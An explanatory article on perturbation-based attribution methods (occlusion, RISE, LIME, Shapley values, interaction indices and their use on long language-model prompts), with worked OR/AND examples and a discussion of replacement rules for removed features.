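# Perturbation-based attribution: explaining classifiers by changing their inputs, and the limits of the method for sequential decisions

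## Explaining a model's output by changing its input

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. An investigator changes one part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for each part produces a score for that part's contribution. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it applies equally to an image classifier, a model that reads rows of a table, or an agent playing a game.

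In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a neural network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It labelled one photograph of a dog "pomeranian", a small breed. To find which parts of the photograph produced that label, they slid a grey square across it and recorded the network's probability for "pomeranian" at each position. The top label stayed the same for most positions. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability dropped sharply, and if a ball elsewhere in the picture remained visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

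### Features, scores and attributions

A feature is a part of the input that receives a score, such as a pixel, a region of an image, a word, a column of a table or a component of an agent's state. The investigator decides how finely to divide the input. For example, Zeiler and Fergus scored square patches, though they could have scored single pixels.

An attribution is the full list of scores for one output. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example from the Titanic's passenger list. About 32% of passengers survived, and a classifier gives one passenger a 67% chance of surviving. The features are her sex, her class of travel and whether she was an adult. The attribution has a large positive score for being female, a negative score for travelling third class and a slight negative score for being an adult. For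 an image, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

That Titanic classifier is a simple naive Bayes model whose equation splits into one term per feature, so you can read the scores directly from it. For most models, which don't split this way, perturbation is an alternative. It means deliberately changing the input, usually to remove the information that a feature carries. In the simplest version, a feature's score is the output for the original input minus the output after the change. A positive score means that the feature raised the output.

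An explanation can depend on which number is treated as the output. A classifier typically computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. A class's probability can therefore rise only because the logits of other classes fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they searched for images that a network would rate as typical of a class.

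Suppose a network has only two classes and gives "pomeranian" a logit of 2 and "tennis ball" a logit of 0, so the probability of "pomeranian" is 0.88. Suppose also that covering the ball lowers the "tennis ball" logit to −2 and leaves the "pomeranian" logit unchanged. The probability of "pomeranian" then rises to 0.98. The ball's score is zero when measured on the "pomeranian" logit and −0.10 when measured on the probability. Both scores are correct, so a saliency map is hard to interpret unless it states which output it refers to.

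### Finite changes and infinitesimal ones

The main alternative to perturbation is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the logit would respond to an infinitesimal change in that pixel, and drew the sizes of the derivatives as a saliency map. A single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives. Perturbation needs at least one run of the model per feature (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*), and some variants have taken hours for one image. However, perturbation needs only query access, the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, while gradient methods need a differentiable model and access to its weights. Gradient methods can also miss important features. Where the output has levelled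 off, the derivative is close to zero even for a feature whose removal would change the output a great deal, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

Gradients and removal can rank features in opposite orders without either being wrong. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that forecasts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the forecast is $115,000. The second investment matters more by the gradient, because each extra dollar there adds $10 to the forecast, compared with $1.05 for the first. The first matters far more by removal, because the forecast drops by $105,000 without it and by only $10,000 without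 the second. The gradient is useful for deciding where to invest another dollar, and the removal scores for explaining where the $115,000 came from. Ancona and colleagues also show that the score from setting a feature to zero equals the feature's value times the average gradient along the way from zero to that value.

### Where the method came from

General-purpose perturbation methods for classifiers go back at least to 2008. Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe two from that year, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Lemaire and colleagues. Both methods vary the value of one feature, average the model's predictions over the variations, and subtract that average from the original prediction.

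Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out a serious flaw in hiding one feature at a time. The expression 1 OR 1, for example, has the result 1. Hiding either value still leaves the result certain to be 1, because the other value is enough. Both values therefore get a score of zero, as if neither had anything to do with the result. The same thing happens whenever two features carry the same information.

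Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy was to consider every subset of the features. With both values hidden and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and revealing the other after that adds nothing. Each value comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average gain is 1/8. Averaging over orders like this gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The two scores add up to 1/4, which is the difference between the expected result with both values hidden and the result with both known. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the scores from a random sample of orders.

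Zeiler and Fergus used their grey square to test something narrower, whether an image classifier locates the object or only picks up on its surroundings. Covering the object made the correct class less probable, so they concluded that the classifier does locate it. They illustrated this with three photographs. In the one with several objects, looking inside the network and perturbing its input pointed to different parts of the picture. The strongest internal signal they examined came from people's faces, but the output was sensitive to the dog. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) cautions that the result of altering one subset of pixels in one way doesn't carry over to other alterations. LIME and SHAP, now among the most widely used explanation methods, followed Zeiler and Fergus's work in 2016 and 2017.

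### Three choices behind every score

By the end of the decade there were dozens of such methods, often with unrelated names and motivations. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 of them and found that three choices were enough to specify each one.

The first is how to remove a feature. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter paper by the same researchers, notes that most models need a value for every feature, so an investigator can't just leave one out. The replacement rule determines what goes in its place, which may be a constant, a blur, or values sampled from data. Some methods avoid the problem by training a separate model without the feature. Others accept that the altered input may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, as a photograph with a grey square on it usually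 is.

The second choice is which output to measure. It can be a logit, a probability, or the loss, which is a measure of how wrong the prediction was. The change in average loss over a whole dataset shows how much the model depends on a feature in general, rather than for one decision.

Together, these two choices assign a number to every subset *C* of the features. This number, the coalition value *v*(*C*), is the model's output, or expected output, when it keeps only the features in *C*. With *d* features there are 2^*d* coalition values, too many to read, so the third choice is how to summarise them. The options include removing one feature at a time, computing Shapley values, and searching for a small subset that preserves the output by itself.

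| Method | What stands in for a removed feature | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus) | A constant | One prediction | Remove one patch at a time |
| Sampling method (Štrumbelj and Kononenko) | Any possible value, all equally likely | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | The feature's values from other rows of the data | Loss over a dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
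| SAGE | Values that fit the features kept | Loss over a dataset | Shapley value |

Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. Different combinations can give different scores for the same model and input, even for 1 OR 1. Removing one value at a time gives each value a score of 0, whatever replaces the missing value. Shapley values give each a score of 1/8 if the replacement is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 1/2 if it is always 0, because the first value added then raises the result from 0 to 1.

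Every difficulty with perturbation scores comes from one of these choices. The stand-in may distort the input, the output measured may differ from the one the reader has in mind, or the summary may hide how features act together. Sarpong and Commey reach much the same view in a wider survey that also covers gradient methods. They trace the common failures to five choices, where Covert and colleagues have three, and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

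### When an output changes the next input

A classifier's task ends when it produces a label, whereas an agent acts, receives a new input that depends partly on its action, and acts again. The terms for this process come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates them with a robot that collects empty cans in an office.

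The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. For this robot, it is the battery level, either high or low. The actions are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, recharging. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action: 1 for every can, and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from its current state or its history of observations. A trajectory is one run of states, actions and rewards. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, often discounted so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

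Sutton and Barto leave most of the quantities as symbols, so we will use example numbers. On average, a completed search brings in two cans and a period of waiting brings in half a can. Searching with a high battery leaves it high half the time and low otherwise. Searching with a low battery leaves it low half the time and drains it completely otherwise, in which case the robot collects nothing and someone has to rescue it and recharge its battery to high. The policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, and γ is 1/2.

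The state value *V*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* under the policy. Each state's value is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

*V*(high) = 2 + ½ × [½ *V*(high) + ½ *V*(low)]

*V*(low) = 0 + ½ × *V*(high)

The solution is *V*(high) = 3.2 and *V*(low) = 1.6. The action value *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. When the battery is low, the three actions compare as follows.

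| Action on a low battery | Expected reward now | *Q*(low, action) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Recharge | 0 | 1.6 |

Waiting gives the highest reward in the next step, but recharging gives the highest reward overall because it returns the robot to the state where searching is safe.

While the robot's battery is low, an investigator makes the gauge read "high" for a single step, and the policy's output switches from recharging to searching. With a classifier, the effect would stop there, since the next photograph doesn't depend on the last label. The robot, however, goes searching, and half the time its battery dies. Its expected return falls from 1.6 to 0.7. The next reading changes too. It would certainly have been high after recharging, but after the search it is low half the time. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *From Features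 to Actions*. In what they call the static setting, the thing to explain is one prediction, *y* = *f*(*x*). For an agent it is the trajectory, because success or failure belongs to the whole run and errors can compound from step to step. An attribution for the robot's one altered decision would register the switch from recharging to searching but not the battery failure that can follow.

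## How occlusion, random masks, LIME and SHAP compute their scores

The main perturbation methods differ in which coalitions of features they try and how they turn the coalition values into scores. We can work through each method by hand on two models that each have two features. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, the input is (1, 1), and removing a feature sets it to 0, although another replacement could change the scores. One model computes OR, which is 1 if at least one feature is 1, and the other computes AND, which is 1 only if both are 1.

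| Features kept | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The outputs of OR and AND both rise from 0 when neither feature is kept to 1 when both are. The features are redundant in OR because either one is enough to produce a 1, while AND requires both.

### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion is the general form of Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. If *D* is the full set of features, the score of feature *i* is the drop in output when only that feature is missing:

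score(*i*) = *v*(*D*) − *v*(*D* without *i*)

For OR, both scores are 1 − 1 = 0, the flaw Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out. For AND, both are 1 − 0 = 1. The AND scores add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1, so occlusion scores can't be read as shares of the output.

With *d* features, occlusion takes *d* + 1 model calls, one for the original input and one for each removal. For an image, the number depends on the size of the patch and how far it moves each time. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran occlusion on 224 × 224-pixel images, moving a 64-pixel square 8 pixels at a time, which gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in all. Patch size also affects the redundancy problem. If a photograph shows two dogs and the square covers only one, the other may keep the label "dog" just as probable.

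### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), hides many parts of an image at once. It multiplies the image by a random mask, runs the model and records the probability of the class of interest. After thousands of masks, a pixel's score is the average probability over the masks that kept it:

score(*i*) ≈ 1/(*N* × *p*) × Σⱼ *f*(*x* ⊙ *m*ⱼ) × *m*ⱼ(*i*)

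Here *N* is the number of masks, *p* is the average value of a mask at a pixel, and *x* ⊙ *m*ⱼ is the image with mask *j* applied. The value *m*ⱼ(*i*) is 1 if mask *j* keeps pixel *i* and 0 if the mask hides it.

Switching each pixel on or off independently would allow 2^50,176 masks for an image of this size. Small scattered changes can also make a network's output change erratically. RISE therefore draws a 7-by-7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random distance. The enlarged mask has values between 0 and 1 where zeros meet ones, so it dims some pixels without blacking them out. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. Some of the maps were still noisy, especially when objects in the picture varied in size.

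Petsiuk and colleagues gave the network a photograph of several sheep, and it assigned some probability to "cow". The map for "cow" was brightest over the only black sheep. The researchers suggest that the network had seen few black sheep in training.

With two features, there are only four masks, so we can compute RISE's averages exactly. For OR, the output is 1 whenever the first feature is present, so both features score 1. For AND, when one feature is present, the other is present half the time, so both score 1/2. The scores differ between the two models because OR outputs 1 more often than AND. A third feature that neither model used would score 3/4 for OR and 1/4 for AND, which are the average outputs over all the masks. The two real features score 1/4 more than that in both models. The colours in a RISE map are therefore meaningful only relative to the rest of the same map.

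### Fitting a linear model around the input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) randomly removes parts of an input to build a simple model that should approximate the original model near that input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) represents the input as a list of parts that are either present or absent. The parts are words for text and superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, for images. This choice limits what an explanation can express. The paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

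LIME then draws random subsets of the parts and runs the model on each. It gives each sample *z* a weight that falls with its distance from the original input *x*:

π(*z*) = exp(−distance(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls. Finally, LIME fits a linear model *g*, which adds up one weight for each part that is present, by minimising the weighted squared error:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

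LIME allows at most *K* non-zero weights, to keep the explanation short enough for a reader to take in. It selects *K* features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero. It then refits the weights of those features by ordinary least squares and uses them as the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was relying on a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

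The investigator chooses the number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues report that with 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one image prediction by a large neural network took about ten minutes. Because the samples are random, two runs can produce different scores.

Suppose LIME tries each of the four possible inputs once and weights them equally. Writing *z*₁ and *z*₂ for the presence of the features, the best linear fits are:

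OR: *g* = 1/4 + *z*₁/2 + *z*₂/2

AND: *g* = −1/4 + *z*₁/2 + *z*₂/2

Every feature scores 1/2 in both models. Each fit misses all four outputs by 1/4, and at every output the errors for OR and AND have opposite signs. The difference between redundant features (OR) and necessary ones (AND) is in these errors, which a list of scores leaves out.

Proximity weights can give the two models different scores. If each missing feature divides a sample's weight by four, each feature scores 0.2 for OR and 0.8 for AND. Narrowing the kernel further moves these scores towards 0 and 1, the occlusion scores. So the more LIME distinguishes the two models, the more it undervalues redundant features.

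### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every order in which features could arrive. Grouping the orders by which features came earlier gives a formula in terms of coalitions:

φ(*i*) = Σ *w*(*C*) × [*v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*)]

The sum runs over all coalitions *C* that lack feature *i*. The weights add up to 1 and are divided equally among the *d* possible coalition sizes, then equally among the coalitions of each size. With two features, the empty coalition has weight 1/2 and so does the coalition containing only the other feature. The first feature therefore gets 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 for OR and 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for AND, and the second feature also gets 1/2 in both models.

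Researchers usually justify Shapley values with axioms, which are properties that a fair division of credit should have. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP family of methods, proved that only one additive explanation has three such properties, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) recounts. Local accuracy requires the scores and the baseline output to add up to the model's actual output. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score doesn't fall.

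Shapley values also give interchangeable features equal scores. The two features are interchangeable in both OR and AND, and their scores must add up to 1, so each score is 1/2. Any method that divides the whole output among the features and gives interchangeable features equal scores will produce the same scores for both models. A better way of computing the scores, or a larger sample, can't change that.

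Computing exact Shapley values requires the values of all 2^*d* coalitions, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled feature orders instead. Adding features one at a time in a given order, from the empty coalition to the full input, takes about *d* model calls and gives one contribution per feature.

KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together by fitting a linear model, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that a particular choice of sample weights makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. For a coalition of *k* features out of *d*, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives the weight as proportional to:

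(*d* − 1) / [(number of coalitions of size *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

For the empty coalition and the full input, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, the fit has to match the model's outputs for those two cases exactly, which enforces local accuracy. Among the other coalitions, the weight is largest for those that are almost empty or almost full. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME's kernel instead keeps falling as more features are removed.

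For OR, the fit must be 0 with neither feature and 1 with both, so the two coefficients add up to 1. The other two coalitions, with one feature each, have an output of 1, so the sum of squared errors is (1 − *w*₁)² + (1 − *w*₂)², which is smallest when both coefficients are 1/2. For AND, those two coalitions have an output of 0, and the error is again smallest when both coefficients are 1/2.

Fitting every coalition would still take 2^*d* calls, but KernelSHAP can fit a sample of them. Each call then helps to estimate every feature's score, whereas sampling orders estimates each score separately. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two approaches on two decision trees, one with ten features and one that used only 3 of its 100 features. Regression gave much more accurate Shapley values on both than averaging over sampled orders.

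Zhang and colleagues note that occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and five other prominent methods belong to one family. Each approximates the model near an input with a simpler model, and they differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure error.

### Learning which features to remove

An investigator can also search for the removal that has the greatest effect. In the method that Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2017, the mask is a set of adjustable numbers between 0 and 1, one for each small region of an image. A simple form of their objective is to find the mask *m* that minimises:

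*f*(*x* ⊙ *m*) + λ × Σ (1 − *m*(*i*))

The first term is the output for the masked image, and the second is a penalty for everything the mask removes. The result is a small region whose removal sharply lowers that output. The search uses gradient descent, usually for a few hundred steps, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model's internals, which the other methods don't need. Zhang and colleagues describe a faster variant by Dabkowski and Gal, who trained a second network once to produce a mask for any new image in a single pass.

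With λ set to 0.3 in the two-feature example, the objective for OR is 1 with both features kept, 1.3 with one removed and 0.6 with both removed, so the best mask removes both. For AND, the values are 1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the best mask removes one feature. The learned mask therefore differs between OR and AND, but for AND the choice of feature is arbitrary, and a reader who sees only one highlighted could conclude that the other doesn't matter. The result also depends on λ, since the best mask for OR removes nothing when λ is above 1/2.

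| Method | Result for OR | Result for AND | Model calls for *d* features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | *d* + 1 |
| RISE | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4,000 to 8,000 in the original tests on images |
| LIME with equal weights | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Chosen by the investigator, often 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2^*d* |
| KernelSHAP | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Chosen by the investigator, up to 2^*d* |
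| Learned mask, λ = 0.3 | Removes both | Removes either one | One forward and one backward pass per step |

### Scoring features together

The difference between OR and AND matters to anyone who wants to act on an explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who has a low income and a short credit history. If the model rejects people with either problem, the applicant has to fix both, but if it rejects only people with both problems, fixing one is enough. Shapley values give the two problems equal scores, and those scores are the same under both rules. Occlusion scores differ between the rules, but only because both problems score zero under the first.

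Using occlusion and Shapley values together helps a little. A feature with an occlusion score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/2 probably has a substitute somewhere in the input, but with a hundred features, the two scores aren't enough to identify it.

An interaction score measures what a group of features does beyond the separate effects of its members. For two features *i* and *j* added to a coalition *C*, it starts from this difference:

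*v*(*C* with both) − *v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C* with *j*) + *v*(*C*)

When the starting coalition is empty, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND. A negative score means that the features' effects overlap, and a positive score means that the features together have an effect that neither has alone.

This also explains why the Shapley values for OR and AND are the same. We can write OR as *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₁*z*₂, so each feature has an effect of 1 by itself and the pair has an effect of −1. AND is *z*₁*z*₂, so the features have no individual effects and the pair has an effect of 1. The Shapley value divides the effect of each group equally among its members, so each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in OR and 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 in AND.

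In a larger model, the interaction between two features can depend on which others are present, so an interaction index averages the difference over coalitions. The Shapley interaction index uses weights like those of Shapley values, while the Banzhaf index weights all coalitions equally. Calculating either index exactly again takes 2^*d* model calls. There are also far more scores to estimate, since a hundred words form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 features.

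### Long prompts

A prompt for a language model may contain thousands of words, and every coalition value requires another run of the model. Researchers first reduced the computation needed for individual scores. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the sentences of a document that a model uses to answer a question. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability *p* that the model would still generate its original answer, and fits a linear model with the Lasso. Before fitting, it converts *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) because a linear model fits an unbounded number more easily.

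In one example, the document had 98 sentences and ContextCite used 32 model calls, about a third of what occlusion would need. So few calls can be enough because only a few sentences usually matter for any one answer. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect here, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A linear model works well in such cases. If the two sentences had stated the same fact, they would have behaved like the inputs to an OR, and removing only one would have had little effect.

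Occlusion can also be done with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) runs the removals on a smaller model instead of the one being explained, or scores large blocks of text first and examines only the important ones in detail. The smaller the substitute model, the less its scores agree with those of the original.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that needs no new removals to explain a model's output on a new prompt. Most language models contain hundreds of attention heads, components that compute how much weight to give each earlier word when producing the next one. Averaging those weights can give very inaccurate attributions, so AT2 uses removals on a set of training prompts to learn how much each head should count. For a new prompt, it combines attention weights that the model has already computed. The scores were about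 as accurate as those from methods that repeat the removals for every prompt, and took several times less computation. AT2 needs the attention weights, so it doesn't work with query access alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to trace an answer back to the reasoning that a model had written before answering.

These methods give one score per piece of text, which can mislead when the effect of a word depends on the words around it. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as each being positive, although only the combination is. SPEX searches for such combinations in inputs of up to about 1,000 features.

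It relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites the coalition values as a sum of simple patterns:

*v*(*C*) = Σ ± *F*(*T*)

Each group of features *T* has one coefficient *F*(*T*), which is added when *C* contains an even number of the group's members and subtracted when it contains an odd number. OR and AND have the same coefficients for single features. The coefficient of the pair is −1/4 for OR and 1/4 for AND, which is exactly the error left by the linear fits.

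A prompt of 1,000 words has 2^1,000 coefficients, but Kang and colleagues found that nearly all of them are close to zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for a related kind of interaction in language models. SPEX exploits this by choosing masks that combine the coefficients into a much smaller number of sums, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. To identify the group of words that a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX shifts the masks in a planned way. Each shift flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in the group, so the sequence of flips encodes the group. An error-correcting code of the kind used in communications makes the decoding tolerant of noise.

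The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 features to 1,000 requires only one and a half times as many calls. The number is still high, at about 20,000 calls for interactions of up to five features among 100, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about passages of text. They measured faithfulness by how well an explanation predicted the model's output under 10,000 new random masks:

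*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the explanation) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score features individually. This measure of faithfulness suits some methods better than others, because a random mask typically removes about half the words, whereas KernelSHAP gives most weight to coalitions that are nearly full or nearly empty. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP can have a negative *R*² on this test, which is worse than always predicting the average, while the Lasso does much better.

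In another experiment, Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem. The trolley was moving away from the five people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up in which replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is consistent with the model reacting to the familiar wording of the original puzzle. The evidence for a four-way interaction would be stronger if replacing only "pulling" and "lever" had also failed to help,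 but the paper doesn't report that result.

ProxySPEX reduces the computation needed by using a second regularity. When a large group of words has an important interaction, its smaller subgroups usually do too. In examples from film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from an important group were also important. Boosted decision trees, which are sums of many small trees, learn this kind of structure well. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks, trains the trees to predict the results and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce what the trees had learned.

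With ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues matched the faithfulness of SPEX using about a tenth of the model calls. The speedup was smaller, about threefold on film reviews and fivefold on image captions, because training the trees also takes time. Across inputs of up to 512 words, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the Lasso. It does worse when interactions lack the expected structure. One example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature has any average effect by itself, so when a tree chooses one feature at a time, choosing either one first doesn't improve its fit.

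The interactions of the trees may differ from those of the language model, even when they are computed exactly. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which computes the trees' interactions exactly and then estimates a correction from the trees' errors on the sampled coalitions. The exact computation is also much faster, because its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the depth of a tree. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method.

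The correction is useful mainly for small inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model calls is far greater than *d*^(*k* − 1), where *d* is the number of features and *k* is the size of the largest group. For groups of three among 1,000 words, that means far more than a million calls. Without the correction, the method handles more than 1,000 features, but its accuracy at that scale is harder to check. Thies and colleagues computed exact scores by brute force only for inputs of up to 25 features. For larger tables, they relied on tree-based models, which may favour a tree-based method. The evidence for accurate interaction scores on a prompt of 1,000 words is therefore indirect.

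Some tasks don't need interactions at all. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes switching off attention heads, instead of deleting words, to find the ones a language model uses for arithmetic. A method that scored heads individually needed 300 evaluations to search all 1,024. Switching off its five highest-ranked heads affected accuracy about as much as switching off the five that ProxySPEX chose after 500 evaluations on only 96 heads. ProxySPEX had a tenth of the evaluations that Butler and colleagues had used in similar experiments, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would compare if ProxySPEX had the full number.

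## What stands in for a removed feature

The OR and AND examples replaced each removed feature with 0. The choice of replacement matters most when features are related, like neighbouring pixels or a person's age and income. A value that is ordinary by itself can then be impossible in combination with the remaining features.

### Constants, blurs and noise

The simplest replacement rule uses a constant, such as zero in RISE or a default colour like grey when LIME explains an image.

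When a constant replaces removed features, a feature that already equals the constant gets an occlusion score and a Shapley value of zero, because replacing it changes nothing. If the constant is black, a black dog's fur scores zero no matter how much the classifier relies on it.

A constant can also add information. A grey square has straight edges and an even surface, and a network may react to both. Suppose covering a dog's ear removes evidence worth 1 in the "dog" logit, but the square raises the logit by 0.6. Occlusion then gives the ear a score of 0.4. If the square raised the logit by 1.5, the score would be −0.5, as if the ear had counted against "dog". The score combines the effects of removing the ear and adding the square, so it can't show how large each one is. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical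 classifier that tends to label an image "dog" if it has many random black pixels. Shapley values for a photograph of a dog would then partly measure the classifier's reaction to black pixels.

For images, Sarpong and Commey advise against using zero and suggest a blurred image or the average of the training images instead. They note that the average image in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is uniformly grey, so averaging can produce the grey square again.

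Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, as in Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks. This avoids hard edges but leaves some of the information in place. Covert and colleagues give the example of a mountain, which is so large and smooth that it is still visible after blurring. By their definition, a feature is removed only when its original value can no longer affect the result. A blurred patch fails this test because its colours depend on the pixels it hides. LIME's rule for tables also fails, because it replaces a category with any category except the original, so a feature with only two possible values always flips to the other one.

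Replacing a feature with random noise erases its original value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's rule does this by choosing the replacement at random, with every possible value equally likely. But a patch of random pixels looks no more like part of a photograph than a grey square does. In a table, the rule makes rare values as likely as common ones. If 1% of patients have a disease, half of the altered records will show it.

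### Replacements that could be real

A generative model can fill the gap with something plausible. Covert and colleagues describe FIDO-CA, a method by Chang and colleagues that fills in the missing part of an image using a model trained to complete pictures from what remains. This avoids the edges of a grey square, but the explanation then depends on a second model. If a dog's face is removed and that model generates another dog's face to match the body, the classifier's output may barely change. The face then gets a low score, even if the classifier relies on faces.

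For tables, an investigator can take replacements from other rows of the data. Marginal replacement draws them from all rows, whatever the kept features are. Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the kept features:

marginal: *v*(*C*) = average of *f*(*x* in *C*, *X* elsewhere) over all *X* in the data

conditional: *v*(*C*) = average of *f*(*X*) over those *X* that equal *x* in *C*

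Many papers call marginal replacement interventional and conditional replacement observational. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Marginal replacement of pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, while conditional replacement never produces a pregnant man.

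*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) uses one equation for constant, marginal and conditional replacement. All three average the model's output over a probability distribution for the missing values, and they differ only in which distribution they use. In constant replacement, the distribution puts all the probability on one value.

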